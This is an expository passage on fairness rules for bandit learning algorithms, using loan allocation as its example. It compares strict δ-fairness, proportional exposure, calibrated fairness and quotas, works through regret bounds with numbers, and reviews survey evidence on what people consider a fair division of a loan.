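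Sharma and colleagues argue that any policy that rejects arms has linear fairness regret, because even a low-ranked arm should get a positive share. When the learner chooses one arm per round, dropping an arm with fair share s leaves that arm s short in every later round and gives the others together s too much, which adds at least 2s to the regret each round. If A, B and C have means of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40 and f(μ) = μ, C's fair share is 0.24, so dropping C alone adds at least 0.48 per round. The objection applies equally to UCB, which lets a weak arm's share shrink towards zero.

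Linear fairness regret is a defect only to someone who accepts the proportional target. Someone who thinks the best applicant should get every loan would define the fair shares as 1 and 0, and by that definition the proportional lender would have linear fairness regret.

In this setting, even the best learner converges slowly. Sharma and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee fairness regret below the order of T^(2/3), because some differences in merit can be learned only by choosing particular groups, and choosing those groups means departing from the fair shares. Their algorithm matches this rate. On part of a Facebook network with 534 people and ten places, it eventually chose people almost exactly in proportion to their estimated merit.

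### A share for whoever might be best today

Liu and colleagues give a different reason for continuing to choose weaker arms. Their rule, calibrated fairness, requires the learner to choose each arm with the probability that it would give the highest reward in that round. In their earlier example, with a steady first arm and a second that gives a higher reward in 40 percent of rounds, the learner must choose the first 60 percent of the time and the second 40 percent, even if it knows everything about both. Its average reward is 0.08 a round lower than if it always chose the first.

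Liu and colleagues treat each arm as a social group and each choice as hiring one of its members. In an example with two groups, the second has the lower average, but its candidate is the better one in 40 percent of rounds. They want to give individuals a chance of being hired that matches their probability of being the best candidate, instead of favoring a whole group for its higher average.

The rule achieves this only for the group as a whole. The employer doesn't know in which rounds the second group's candidate is better, so that candidate has a 40 percent chance of being hired in every round. The employer picks the better candidate in 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52 percent of rounds, compared with 60 percent if it always hired from the first group. Liu and colleagues note that if the candidates' features fully reveal their quality, the individual version of the strict rule already resolves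 the objection Liu and colleagues raise.

Their fairness regret counts only shortfalls, so always choosing the first arm adds 0.4 a round and tossing a coin adds 0.1. To keep this regret low, they change Thompson sampling. For each arm, the learner draws a possible mean from its beliefs, then draws an imaginary reward using that mean. It picks the arm with the highest imaginary reward. Ordinary Thompson sampling stops after the first draw, so a weaker arm's share disappears as the learner becomes sure of the means. The second draw preserves that share because the rewards remain uncertain.

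If one applicant has repaid a loan and another has defaulted, this method would, with probability 3/4, give the next loan to the one who repaid, while FairBandits would choose between them with equal probability. To reduce such early errors, Liu and colleagues first choose arms uniformly at random for a set number of trials per arm, whether or not the arms' confidence intervals have separated by then. The resulting fairness regret is of order (kT)^(2/3), up to logarithmic factors.

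### A share only while there is doubt

The strict rule and calibrated fairness both compare the learner's choices with the truth about the arms. In *Fairness in Ranking under Uncertainty*, Singh, Kempe and Joachims (2021) compare those choices with what the learner has reason to believe. If, given the evidence, A has probability ρ of being at least as good as B, they want A to be treated at least as well as B with probability ρ.

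They give the example of two products with ten reviews each and average ratings of 3.9 and 3.8 stars. They consider it very unfair to always rank the first product higher, because the evidence is so weak. If single ratings typically vary by about one star and nothing else is known, the first product is better with probability 0.59, so it should come first 59 percent of the time. Uniform choice would put it first 50 percent of the time, which is hardly different.

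The two approaches differ more as evidence accumulates. If both averages are unchanged after 1,000 reviews each, the first product is better with probability 0.99 and should nearly always come first. But even ordinary 95 percent confidence intervals for the two products would still overlap, so a strictly fair platform would keep tossing a coin. Singh and colleagues call a ranking φ-fair if everyone's chance of a high place is at least φ times the probability that they deserve it. The coin toss would achieve a φ of only about 0.51, out of a maximum of 1.

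But if the products are equally good, the second has lost almost all its exposure through bad luck. Singh and colleagues accept this risk because their rule is meant to be fair only given the evidence. Under it, an applicant must also trust the statistical model that turns evidence into probabilities. *Fairness in Ranking under Disparate Uncertainty* (2023) criticizes rankings based on Thompson sampling for ignoring differences between groups in how well the model can predict merit. It derives its own rule from the assumption that a uniform lottery is fair.

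For Singh and colleagues, only the order of merit matters, so once the platform knows that one product is even slightly better, that product should always come first. Joachims also co-wrote the paper on proportional exposure, whose rule would give two well-known albums of almost equal merit about half the exposure each. Singh and colleagues' rule would always put the better album on top.

### Guaranteed minimum shares

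A quota gives an arm a share regardless of its merit. *Achieving Fairness in the Stochastic Multi-Armed Bandit Problem* (Patil, Ghalme and colleagues, 2021) fixes a fraction rᵢ for each arm in advance. After every round t, the learner must have chosen arm i at least rᵢ × t times, rounded down. The platform can also allow a shortfall of up to α choices.

They motivate this with a US government lawsuit that accused Facebook of discrimination in housing advertisements. If an algorithm learns that an advertisement earns more when men see it, it may stop showing it to women. With a quota, both groups keep seeing it. Patil and colleagues defend quotas with Rawls's "veil of ignorance", the idea that fair rules are those people would accept without knowing their own abilities or place in society. Joseph and colleagues also appealed to Rawls, but for a rule that allows a weaker group to get nothing.

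Their method can be added to any bandit algorithm. Before each round, the learner checks how far each arm is behind its quota. If any arm is more than α behind, the learner picks the one furthest behind. Otherwise, the ordinary algorithm chooses. Patil and colleagues prove that if the quotas add up to less than 1 and each is below 1/(k − 1), this method meets them in every run, not just with high probability.

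Ordinary regret would penalize a learner for obeying the quotas. A measure called r-regret avoids this by comparing the learner with one that knows the best arm and chooses the others only as often as the quotas require. Suppose A, B and C have means of 0.70, 0.55 and 0.40, and each has a quota of 20 percent. Over 20,000 loans, the ideal lender gives B and C 4,000 each. This lender has an ordinary regret of 1,800 but an r-regret of zero.

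With quotas, learning adds almost no r-regret, because the compulsory loans to B and C also provide the data needed to tell that A is better. When the method uses UCB1 in this example, Patil and colleagues' bound on r-regret is about 1.9 over the 20,000 loans. Quotas are a greater hindrance when the only goal is to find the best arm quickly. *Fair Best Arm Identification with Fixed Confidence* (Russo and Vannella, 2024) gives a formula for the extra trials. Suppose one of ten arms is the best and the other nine are equally bad. Guaranteeing each of the nine 10 percent of the trials requires 25 percent more trials than having no quotas. Guaranteeing each 11 percent requires nearly seven times as many as having no quotas, because it leaves only 1 percent for the best arm.

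A quota does little to control when an arm is chosen. In one simulation by Patil and colleagues, an arm with a quota of 1 percent was chosen only nine times between rounds 5,000 and 15,000, compared with about 100 if its choices had been spread evenly. The learner had chosen it often at the start, so it was already ahead of its quota. Xue and colleagues add that such guarantees protect arms, not individuals whose features vary. If an arm is a class of applicants, a lender could meet the quota for that class while choosing badly among the applicants in it.

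Quotas also ignore merit among the weaker arms, so B and C get the same minimum even though B is better. Sharma and colleagues object that suitable quotas are hard to set in practice and mean little when there are very many arms.

The table shows how likely these rules would be to choose A, B and C if the lender knew their means. Rewards are 0 or 1, and the last column gives the expected loss per round compared with always choosing A.

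| Rule | A (0.70) | B (0.55) | C (0.40) | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best applicant only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Proportional, f(μ) = exp(10μ) | 0.786 | 0.175 | 0.039 | 0.038 |
| Quota of 20 percent each | 0.600 | 0.200 | 0.200 | 0.090 |
| Calibrated fairness | 0.446 | 0.326 | 0.228 | 0.117 |
| Proportional, f(μ) = μ | 0.424 | 0.333 | 0.242 | 0.123 |

If the lender draws lots with these probabilities, every row satisfies δ-fairness, because no applicant has a better chance than a stronger one. A lender could therefore combine δ-fairness with proportional exposure by continuing to lend to the lower chains and dividing the loans between chains according to f, with equal chances within each chain. As the intervals separated, the shares would approach the proportional ones. The two approaches would then disagree only about the period before the intervals separate, when Wang and colleagues would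 favour applicants who look better and the strict rule would not.

### What people think of dividing a loan

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2020) asked members of the public to judge some of these ideas. Participants read about a loan officer with $50,000 to divide between two applicants, and learned each applicant's repayment rate. They considered three decisions: giving everything to the applicant with the higher rate, splitting the money equally, or dividing it in proportion to the rates.

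In the first study, 200 US residents recruited through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, each saw one of four pairs of repayment rates. Their average age was 39, and 82 percent identified as white. A second study added the applicants' race, and a third added their gender. The shorter first version, *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?* (2018), covers two of the experiments, with samples of 200 and 1,800 people.

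Overall, participants tended to prefer the proportional division. Saxena and colleagues interpret this as support for calibrated fairness, though they say their version simplifies Liu and colleagues' rule. The table shows how much the stronger applicant would receive under each rule, assuming that the loan is either repaid or not and that ties are broken at random.

| Repayment rates | Proportional division | Calibrated fairness |
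|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 | $26,250 |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 | $32,500 |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 | $45,000 |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 | $45,000 |

The amounts are close, but participants saw an option that exactly follows Wang and colleagues' rule with f(μ) = μ, so the survey supports proportional exposure at least as directly as calibrated fairness. For the first pair of applicants, the proportional split also differs from an equal split by only $1,190.

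The applicants' race and gender also affected the answers, and Saxena and colleagues see some support for affirmative action in those answers. None of the three definitions they tested would let race or gender affect how applicants with the same repayment rate are treated.

The survey is a weak test of the strict rule because the rule allows all three decisions for every pair of applicants. Saxena and colleagues reason that people who favoured this rule would support the three equally. But someone can believe that a lender must never favour the weaker applicant and still prefer one of the permitted divisions. Testing whether people reject the rule would have required an option that breaks it, such as giving more money to the applicant with the lower rate.

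Participants also knew the repayment rates, so they never faced the situation in which the strict rule requires a uniform draw. They were dividing a sum of money, and a proportional split of $50,000 at rates of 90 and 10 percent leaves the weaker applicant with $5,000, while a lottery with the same odds leaves one of the two with nothing. People may like the split because everyone gets something, a reason that doesn't apply to a single lottery. It applies better to a long series of lotteries among the same people, whose winnings approach the proportional shares, but the survey did not cover repeated decisions.

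There is little other evidence. The 2021 review *Fairness Perceptions of Algorithmic Decision-Making* lists only one other study that compared formal definitions of fairness for loans. *Who Gets What, According to Whom*, a related survey about allocating services, lists among its limitations hypothetical decisions and a sample that was not representative of US adults. It also warns against treating such opinions as a way to make a model fair.

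## What strict equality costs the learner

δ-fairness costs nothing once a lender knows everybody's mean. The cost arises earlier, while the lender must keep drawing lots among applicants it already has some reason to rank. Every rival rule in the last two sections would let the lender act on that evidence sooner. The first disagreement is therefore about whether equal treatment under uncertainty is worth the reward lost by waiting. In the worst case, waiting multiplies regret by about k, the number of applicants.

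### The regret bound for FairBandits

The bound combines the width of an interval, the length of a chain and the number of loans each applicant has had. After t rounds, an active applicant has had about t/k loans, or more if others have already left. That applicant's interval is therefore about √(2kL/t) wide, where L stands for the logarithm in the radius formula, ln((π(t+1))²/(3δ)). A chain contains at most k intervals, so nobody in the draw is more than k widths below the best applicant. This limits the loss in round t to about

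k × √(2kL/t) = √(2k³L/t)

The sum of 1/√t over T rounds is at most 2√T, so the total regret is at most about √(8k³LT). Joseph and colleagues give the bound as order √(k³T ln(Tk/δ)). Their proof also covers the early rounds, when unlucky draws may have left someone with very few loans. These rounds add a term of about k³, which is smaller than √(k³T) when T exceeds k³.

Without the fairness rule, the best possible regret is of order √(kT), and Kontalexi gives the standard proofs that UCB and successive elimination come within a factor of √(log T) of it. The extra factor of k under FairBandits comes from chaining, which successive elimination avoids by keeping only applicants within about two confidence-interval widths of the best.

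A lender can lose at most 1 per round, or T over T rounds, so a regret bound above T is useless. Ignoring constants and logarithms, √(k³T) falls below T only after k³ rounds, while √(kT) does so after k rounds. This is why Joseph and colleagues call their bound "non-trivial" only after about k³ rounds. The thresholds are 1,000 and 10 rounds for ten applicants, and a million and 100 for a hundred applicants.

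The omitted constants are large. With ten applicants and δ = 0.05, the bound on the loss in a single round first falls below 1 after about 52,000 rounds, which is also when the chain breaks in the earlier example of ten applicants spread between 0 and 1. The bound is still somewhat pessimistic, because it is calculated as if every draw picked the worst applicant.

### Ten applicants a thirtieth apart

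A less extreme example has ten applicants with means of 11/30, 12/30 and so on up to 20/30, or roughly 0.37 to 0.67. Let δ be 0.05, and assume again that averages equal means and that everyone in the draw has had the same number of loans. Neighbours separate when their two radii add up to less than 1/30, which requires more than 1,800 × L loans each. This happens after about 551,000 rounds, when L is 30.6 and each applicant has had about 55,100 loans. All nine links between neighbours then break at once, and only the best applicant remains in the draw.

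Successive elimination uses the same intervals and compares the worst applicant directly with the best. The gap between them is 0.30, so it needs only 2L/0.30² loans, which is 469 when L is about 21.1. The table shows how many loans four of the applicants receive before each method drops them.

| Mean | Gap below the best | Successive elimination | FairBandits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11/30 | 0.300 | 469 | 55,100 |
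| 15/30 | 0.167 | 1,670 | 55,100 |
| 18/30 | 0.067 | 11,600 | 55,100 |
| 19/30 | 0.033 | 49,700 | 55,100 |

The methods treat the weakest applicants very differently, though they treat the runner-up almost alike. FairBandits loses 0.15 per round for 551,000 rounds, or about 82,700 in total. Successive elimination loses about 4,270, roughly a nineteenth as much. In a real run, chance would make some of the observed gaps wider than 1/30, so the first link would probably break several thousand loans earlier.

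Strict equality also hurts the best applicant. Over those 551,000 rounds, FairBandits gives that person one loan in ten, or about 55,000, while successive elimination would give them about 478,000.

No two applicants are tied in this example, and successive elimination drops them in the correct order. If both lenders chose uniformly at random among the remaining applicants, an auditor who knew the true means would find no fault with either lender. FairBandits loses an extra 78,000 because it guards against ties that do not exist but that the lender could not rule out.

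Whether strict equality is practical depends on how often the learner makes decisions. A lender that makes one loan a month would need about 46,000 years to finish the period of random choice, while a platform that makes one choice a second would finish in less than a week.

### Why every fair learner faces a cubic delay

Joseph and colleagues prove that fair learners cannot always avoid this kind of delay. Every δ-fair learner with δ below 1/8 loses a constant amount per round for about k³ ln(1/δ) rounds on some sets of means.

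For k applicants, these sets of means form a staircase whose steps are 1/(3k) apart. A coin toss places applicant i either at 1/3 + i/(3k) or one step higher. Applicant i's upper step is applicant i + 1's lower step, so the two tie when applicant i lands on the upper of its two steps and applicant i + 1 on the lower of its two, which happens with probability 1/4. With ten applicants the steps are 1/30 apart, and the example above is the case in which every coin picks the lower step. Choosing uniformly among the applicants loses about 0.15 per round with ten applicants and about 1/6 with very many.

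The next part of the proof connects fairness, which depends on the true means, with what the lender can learn. Suppose the coins set the means, the lender makes its loans, and we then replace the means with a new set drawn from their distribution given the history. By Bayes' rule, the new means and the history have the same joint distribution as the original means and the history. A fair lender violates fairness under the original means in at most a fraction δ of runs, so the same limit holds under the new means.

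Suppose the lender has favoured one of two neighbours, although the history still leaves a chance of more than 2δ that they tie. Judged against the new means, the lender has then been unfair with probability above 2δ. If this happened in more than half of all runs, the lender would be unfair in more than the allowed fraction δ of runs. So in at least half of the runs, the lender has either given everyone the same probability in every round or gathered enough evidence to reduce the chance of some tie to 2δ or less. These are the only two cases, because if the k probabilities are not all equal, some pair of neighbours must have different ones.

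The lender needs data from many loans to make a tie unlikely. Two neighbours tie only if both are on the step they share, and given the history, the chance of this is the product of their separate probabilities of being on it. To bring the product down to 2δ, the lender must be fairly sure that at least one of them is not on that step. The average of n loans that each end in repayment or default has a standard error of about 1/(2√n). Detecting a difference of 1/(3k) therefore requires n of order k², and the required certainty adds a factor of ln(1/δ).

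The lender must draw uniformly among all k applicants until one of them has received about k² ln(1/δ) loans. Each applicant gets about one loan in every k rounds, so this takes about k³ ln(1/δ) rounds. Two factors of k come from the narrow steps, and the third comes from sharing the loans. A lender who could see what every applicant would have repaid in each round would avoid this third factor.

The printed proof needs a small repair because it bounds the chance of a misleadingly clear record for only one applicant, while such a record for any of the k applicants could break a link. Accounting for all k weakens the result by at most a factor of order ln k. The result keeps the same order if δ is below 1/√T, as the regret bound for FairBandits requires, and the run is longer than k³ rounds.

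The delay is no shorter under the weaker rule, which protects only ties. In every unfair round in the proof, two neighbours have equal means but different probabilities, so the proof never uses the ban on favouring a worse applicant. Kontalexi's tolerance ε does lower the regret bound, because it allows small differences in probability between tied applicants.

### Longer runs

The theorem covers only roughly the first k³ ln(1/δ) rounds. In their Rawlsian paper, Joseph and colleagues combine it with the standard lower bound of order √T and conclude that √(k³T) has the best possible dependence on both k and T, ignoring logarithmic factors. The two lower bounds do not quite prove this for long runs. With ten applicants and ten million rounds, √(k³T) is 100,000, but k³ is 1,000 and even √(kT) is only 10,000.

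Suppose the whole staircase has height h instead of 1/3, so that neighbours are about h/k apart. By the same argument, the lender must draw lots for about k³/h² rounds and loses about h/2 in each. If h is √(k³/T), the draw lasts about T rounds and the total loss is of order √(k³T). FairBandits therefore has the best possible order of regret, up to logarithms, in any run longer than k³ rounds.

### How much of the delay comes from the algorithm

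The lower bound establishes how the delay grows with k but gives little indication of its length. On a staircase with steps of 1/(3k), FairBandits needs about 18k³L rounds to separate the applicants, or about 11,100 rounds for three applicants, 551,000 for ten and 814 million for a hundred.

Part of this delay comes from keeping every interval valid in every round. Suppose a lender instead draws lots for a fixed number of rounds and then compares all the applicants once. By Hoeffding's inequality, it can replace L with ln(2k/δ), which is 6.0 for ten applicants and δ = 0.05. It needs about 10,800 loans per applicant instead of 55,100. This lender is still δ-fair, and its delay still grows with k³, apart from the logarithm. But it would have to guess the size of the gaps in advance to know when to make the comparison.

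The lower bound is loose in the other direction. With δ = 0.05, its proof counts an applicant as placed on a step once the odds reach about two to one. Among ten applicants, at least one will probably reach those odds by luck after about 50 loans each. The proof therefore guarantees only a few hundred rounds of uniform choice here, compared with about 108,000 for the single comparison and 551,000 for FairBandits. The shortest delay that any fair method could achieve is somewhere between a few hundred and 108,000 rounds.

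The upper and lower bounds have the same order, so a large improvement requires changing the problem. Kontalexi changes the definition of fairness. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* keeps the strict definition but adds assumptions, including that each arm is clearly the best in some contexts. Under these assumptions, fairness raises regret only from order log T to order log² T.

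### When equality is cheap

Equality adds little to the learner's loss when there are few applicants or when the best are clearly ahead. With two applicants, both removal rules drop the weaker one at the same moment. In the ten-applicant example, suppose the best applicant has a mean of 0.90 instead of 0.67, with the other nine unchanged. The top link then spans a gap of 0.27 and breaks after about 610 loans to each applicant, at which point FairBandits drops the other nine together. FairBandits loses about 2,190 and successive elimination about 930, so fairness adds about 1,260 to the loss, down from 78,000.

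This is much the same when several applicants tie for best, because the lender loses nothing by sharing loans among them. The lender also loses little per round when all the applicants are nearly alike. Ten applicants within 0.01 of one another may share the loans for a very long time, but the lender loses at most 0.01 per round.

Even spacing is close to the worst case, because the delay depends on the widest gap. If the best and worst of the ten applicants kept their means and the other eight had random means in between, the widest gap would average about 0.094 instead of 0.033. A gap that wide opens after about 5,900 loans to each applicant. Everyone below it then drops out, but the applicants above it may take much longer to separate.

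The loss also stops growing once only the best arms remain. Joseph and colleagues note that they could therefore have stated a bound that grows only with the logarithm of T by assuming minimum gaps between the means. In the original example, the 82,700 that FairBandits loses is 12 percent of the best possible reward over a million loans, but 1.2 percent over ten million.

Some rival rules lose more than FairBandits in the long run. A lender who already knows the ten means and divides the loans in proportion to them loses 0.132 in every round, slightly less than the uniform draw. Because this loss continues indefinitely, after about 625,000 loans the total exceeds what FairBandits will ever lose. The strict rule therefore suits a lender who will make the same choice millions of times better than one who needs good results soon, provided the applicants' merit stays fixed for that long.

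### Who bears the cost

Regret adds up the losses regardless of who bears them. *Pragmatic Fairness* (2023) describes the strict rule as mainly a more cautious way of exploring. It considers learning by trial and error better suited to uses such as apps, where each choice matters little, and objects that in other uses individuals may bear the losses from the learner's exploration. It favors learning from existing data when experiments could do harm.

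This objection is strongest when each round affects a different person. In a clinical trial the arms are treatments and each round is a patient, so an early patient who gets a poor treatment gains nothing from the better choices made later. *Price of Fairness in Bandits* (Sarkar, Dutta and Chowdhury, 2026) measures fairness to the patients by averaging the expected rewards from all rounds, with extra weight on the lowest. For expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.1, the ordinary average is 0.5, but the harmonic mean, one of the averages the paper studies, is 0.18. A parameter q sets the extra weight. Setting q = 1 gives the harmonic mean, and larger values put still more weight on the worst rounds.

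By this measure, uniform exploration can be wasteful. If only one of k treatments works, each early patient has a 1/k chance of getting it under a uniform draw. The best earlier method began by exploring uniformly, and it guaranteed a loss of at most order k^((q+1)/2)/√T. Sarkar and colleagues prove that for q above 1, a loss of order k^(q/2)/√T is unavoidable, and they design a method that comes within logarithmic factors of it. Ignoring those factors, the new guarantee is better by a factor of √k, which is ten for a hundred treatments.

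The method puts the treatments in a random order and tries those near the front more often. It soon finds one that reliably has some benefit, called the anchor. It then pairs each risky trial with a trial of the anchor, so that patients keep a reasonable chance of benefiting while the search continues.

A δ-fair learner could not do this, because favouring the anchor breaks the strict rule. The anchor is only known to work, and a treatment with few trials may be just as good. Breaking the rule hardly matters if the arms are drugs, because a drug has no claim to equal treatment. But when the arms are loan applicants, the anchor is a borrower who gets extra loans because they came early in a random order, and an equally good applicant further back has a reason to complain.

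## Whether fairness stays affordable when merit depends on individual features

In the basic model, the same applicants return every month, so a lender can draw lots until it has thousands of results for each one. Real lenders seldom see an applicant that often. They have each applicant's income, education and past defaults, and the results of loans to other people with similar records. The strict rule still applies, but how much the lender loses by following it now depends largely on how merit is related to these features.

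### A new individual in every round

In the fuller model mentioned earlier, each group presents a new member in every round, and that person's features are the context. The context of group j's applicant is xⱼ, and the function fⱼ turns that group's features into expected reward. The lender knows only that fⱼ belongs to some class of functions, such as weighted sums of the features. The definition of δ-fairness stays the same, with fⱼ(xⱼ) in place of the fixed mean μⱼ. Joseph and colleagues require it for every possible sequence of contexts, including one that an adversary picks to make learning hard.

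The lender can no longer drop an arm permanently, because a group whose applicant is weak today may have the strongest one tomorrow. It must recompute the top chain every round. But each loan also provides evidence about everyone in the group with similar features, including people who have not yet applied.

### Learners that can answer "I don't know"

Joseph and colleagues connect fair learning to an older model called KWIK, short for "knows what it knows". A KWIK learner receives examples one at a time and, for each, either predicts a value or answers "I don't know". With probability at least 1 − δ, every prediction must be within ε of the true value. The learner sees a noisy observation of the true value only after answering "I don't know". The KWIK bound m is the maximum number of times it can give this answer on any sequence of examples.

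In most learning models, a learner that guesses does well if it is rarely wrong. It may still be a poor KWIK learner, because it cannot tell which of its guesses are wrong. A fair lender must also know when it is unsure, since it may favour an applicant only once the evidence shows that this applicant is better.

KWIKToFair, an algorithm in the same paper, builds a fair lender from KWIK learners, one for each group. Each learner either makes a prediction for its group's applicant that day or outputs "I don't know". If any learner outputs "I don't know", the lender chooses uniformly at random among all k applicants. Otherwise, it forms an interval extending ε on either side of each prediction and chooses uniformly at random within the top chain, as FairBandits does.

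When every learner makes a prediction, nobody in the top chain is more than 2kε below the best applicant. When a learner outputs "don't know", the lender may lose up to 1 in that round. That learner gets an observation only if the lottery picks its group, which happens with probability 1/k. It can therefore take about km rounds to use up its m permitted "don't know" outputs, and all k learners together may need about k²m rounds. A smaller ε reduces the loss in rounds where every learner makes a prediction but increases m, so the algorithm sets ε to balance the two effects.

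Conversely, a fair lender with low regret can serve as a KWIK learner. Suppose we want to predict the merit of an applicant whose true merit is 0.63. We invent a rival, set its merit to 0, 0.1, 0.2 and so on up to 1, and check the fair lender's selection probabilities at each setting. If the lender would favour the applicant over a rival worth 0.5 but favour a rival worth 0.7 over the applicant, the applicant's merit must be between 0.5 and 0.7. So if the lender would choose between them with equal probability only when the rival is worth 0.6, we can predict 0.5 and be wrong by less than 0.2.

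If the lender would toss a coin at two or more settings, we answer "I don't know" and have it make a real choice at one of two such settings, picked at random. The two settings are at least 0.1 apart, so they differ from the true merit by at least 0.05 on average, and the coin toss adds at least 0.025 to the lender's expected regret. A lender with low regret cannot do this often, so we rarely answer "I don't know".

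### Weighted sums and checklists

For linear rewards, where merit is a weighted sum of d features, a KWIK learner exists with m of the order of d³/ε⁴. Joseph and colleagues use it to get regret of the order of T^(4/5) k^(6/5) d^(3/5), up to logarithms, or k³ ln(k/δ) if that is larger. This bound is polynomial in the number of groups and features, but still high. With ten of each, it falls below T only after about k⁶d³, or one billion, rounds.

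Suppose applicants repay exactly when they have everything on an unknown checklist, such as a degree, a clean driving record and no past default. This kind of rule is called a conjunction. The checklist may be any combination of d yes-or-no features.

An ordinary lender can start with a list of all d features, assume each is necessary, and cross one off whenever somebody repays without it. Each such repayment removes at least one feature, so this can happen at most d times per group. Joseph and colleagues describe a method of this kind with regret on the order of k²d. The method is unfair whenever two applicants are equally good but only one has every feature still on the list, because it prefers that applicant.

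A fair lender cannot act on a provisional checklist. Suppose that applicants arrive in order of how many features they have, starting with the fewest, and that everyone so far has turned out to be a bad risk. Today's applicant has only a degree and a clean driving record. This applicant will repay if the checklist contains exactly those two items and default if it contains more, and both possibilities fit all the earlier results. The same is true of every combination except the one with all d features, so the lender faces 2^d − 1 uncertain applicants in a row, which is over a million for 20 features.

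In each of these rounds the lender must toss a coin, even if it knows whether the rival will repay. For one of the two types of rival, the toss loses half a loan's reward on average, so if both types are equally likely, the lender loses an average of a quarter of a loan's reward per round. Joseph and colleagues conclude that when δ is below 1/(2T), any fair learner has worst-case regret of at least order 2^d. The proof needs applicants to arrive in a very inconvenient order, which is unlikely in a real pool, but the ordinary lender copes with any order.

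### Intervals from ridge regression

In *Fair Algorithms for Infinite and Contextual Bandits*, Joseph and colleagues greatly reduce the cost for linear rewards. They also drop the groups. Up to k individuals arrive in each round, and one set of weights applies to everyone. The lender estimates the weights by ridge regression, a version of least squares with a penalty that keeps the estimates small when there is little data. For an individual with features x, the interval extends on either side of the predicted reward by

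√(xᵀV⁻¹x) × ( √(2d ln((1 + t/γ)/δ)) + √γ )

Here γ is the penalty strength, and the matrix V is γ times the identity matrix plus the sum of xxᵀ over everyone chosen so far. The first factor is small for someone who resembles many past borrowers and large for someone with an unfamiliar mix of features. If everyone has a single feature equal to 1, this factor is 1/√(n + γ) after n loans, so the interval shrinks at nearly the same rate as in the basic model.

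The resulting algorithm, RidgeFair, chooses uniformly at random within the top chain of these intervals. With one loan per round, its regret is on the order of dk√T, up to logarithmic factors. If each group needs its own weights, the lender can treat them as a single list of dk weights, and the regret becomes dk²√T. With ten groups and ten features, this bound falls below T after about a million rounds, compared with a billion for KWIKToFair.

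The factor of k again comes from chaining. In each round, a UCB learner loses at most about the width of one interval and gets data on the person with that interval. RidgeFair may lose the combined width of all the intervals in the chain but gets data on only one person in it. Because it picks that person uniformly at random, the combined width is at most k times the expected width of the chosen person's interval.

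### When the choices form a continuum

The same paper also considers infinitely many options in every round. The options fill a solid region, such as a square, and the reward is a weighted sum of the coordinates, so the best option is a corner. The paper's algorithm, FairGap, compares the two corners that look best. It picks the better corner if their intervals don't overlap, and otherwise picks a point uniformly at random from the whole region. It can't randomize over a smaller set while the intervals overlap, because points that lie arbitrarily close together link every option to every other.

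FairGap's regret is on the order of log T/Δ², where Δ is the difference in reward between the best corner and the next best, regardless of the number of options. Joseph and colleagues prove that when the set of options is a square, every fair learner must have regret of about 1/Δ, up to logarithmic factors. So no fair learner can guarantee low regret for all values of Δ, although ordinary learners can.

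Fair learning fails completely when the choices are all the points on a circle. Every point has neighbours so similar to it that no finite amount of data can rank them. These neighbours form a chain around the whole circle, so a fair learner has to choose uniformly among all the points forever. If the circle has radius 1 and the weight vector has length 1, the best point earns 1 and the average point earns 0, so the learner loses 1 per round on average. A large pool of loan applicants can have a similar problem if its members differ only slightly from one another all the way from the best to the worst.

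### Fairness for every possible context

The results so far hold even for the worst possible sequence of contexts. *Attack-Resistant Uniform Fairness for Linear and Smooth Contextual Bandits* instead assumes that contexts are random, and finds much lower regret. As in the earlier example of video creators, there are k fixed arms, each with its own weights, and they all share one context per round, the viewer's profile x. The strict rule must hold for every x that could occur, whereas Joseph and colleagues require it only for the contexts that do occur.

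The paper makes three assumptions about linear rewards:

- Viewers are independent draws from one fixed distribution, and their features vary continuously within a bounded range.
- Close contests are rare. For any two arms and any ρ, the chance that their merits differ, but by no more than ρ, is at most Lρ for some constant L. This is called a margin condition.
- Each arm is the best by more than some amount h for at least a fraction p of viewers, and these viewers are varied enough for the learner to estimate the arm's weights from them.

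The algorithm, Fair OLS, keeps two estimates of each arm's weights, both from ordinary least squares:

1. For an opening period proportional to log T, it chooses arms uniformly at random. It then calculates initial estimates and never updates them.
2. In each later round, it uses the initial estimates to predict every arm's reward for the current viewer. It links arms whose predictions differ by at most h/2 and keeps only those chained to the highest. If one arm remains, it chooses that arm.
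3. If several remain, it predicts their rewards again using all the data so far. It links arms whose new predictions differ by at most εₜ, keeps those chained to the highest, and chooses uniformly among them.

The threshold εₜ is a constant times √(log T/t), so it shrinks as data accumulate. With high probability, the new predictions are all within εₜ/2 of the truth, so if two of them differ by more than εₜ, the arm with the higher prediction is better. With suitable constants, the algorithm is fair with probability at least 1 − 1/T.

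The initial estimates are rough, but with high probability they are accurate to within h/4. If one arm is best for a viewer by more than h, its prediction is then more than h/2 above all the others, so the algorithm is certain to choose it. Each arm therefore gets data from at least a fraction p of the later rounds, on average, without relying on the lottery.

### Where the extra logarithm comes from

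The regret of Fair OLS grows as log² T. Without the fairness rule, log T is the best possible order.

A learner that chooses uniformly within a chain loses at most kεₜ in round t, because the chain has at most k arms. It loses anything only if the best arms for that viewer are nearly tied, and by the margin condition the probability of this is also proportional to εₜ. The expected loss in round t is therefore of order εₜ², or log T/t. Since 1/t sums to about log T over T rounds, the total expected loss is of order log² T.

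The paper proves that no fair learner with δ on the order of 1/T can improve on this rate. The proof uses only two arms and a context x, which is a random number between −1 and 1. Arm 1 has merit x, and arm 2 has the same unknown merit θ for every viewer. Each reward varies around the arm's merit with standard deviation 1.

Suppose that θ is near 0, the run has a million rounds, and after 10,000 of them the learner has 5,000 observations of arm 2. Its estimate of θ then has a standard error of 0.014. An ordinary learner that picks whichever arm looks better chooses the worse arm only when x lies between θ and the estimate. Such rounds are rare and the loss in each is small, so the average loss is about 0.00005 per round.

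With δ at one in a million, the proof shows that a fair learner can hardly ever favour an arm with more than a one-in-a-thousand chance of being worse. It must toss a coin whenever x is within about 3.1 standard errors of the estimate, which happens for about 4 percent of viewers. The average loss is then about 0.0005 per round, ten times as high. This ratio is roughly the square of the required number of standard errors. That number grows like √(log T), so the ratio grows like log T and would be about 24 in a run of a trillion rounds.

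### Why this looks so much cheaper than the cubic bound

In the staircase example used to prove the cubic bound, the same neighbouring arms are separated by the same small gap in every round, and the learner gets data on them only by choosing among them at random. When viewers are drawn at random, one arm is clearly best in most rounds, so the learner can choose it without loss and still collect useful data.

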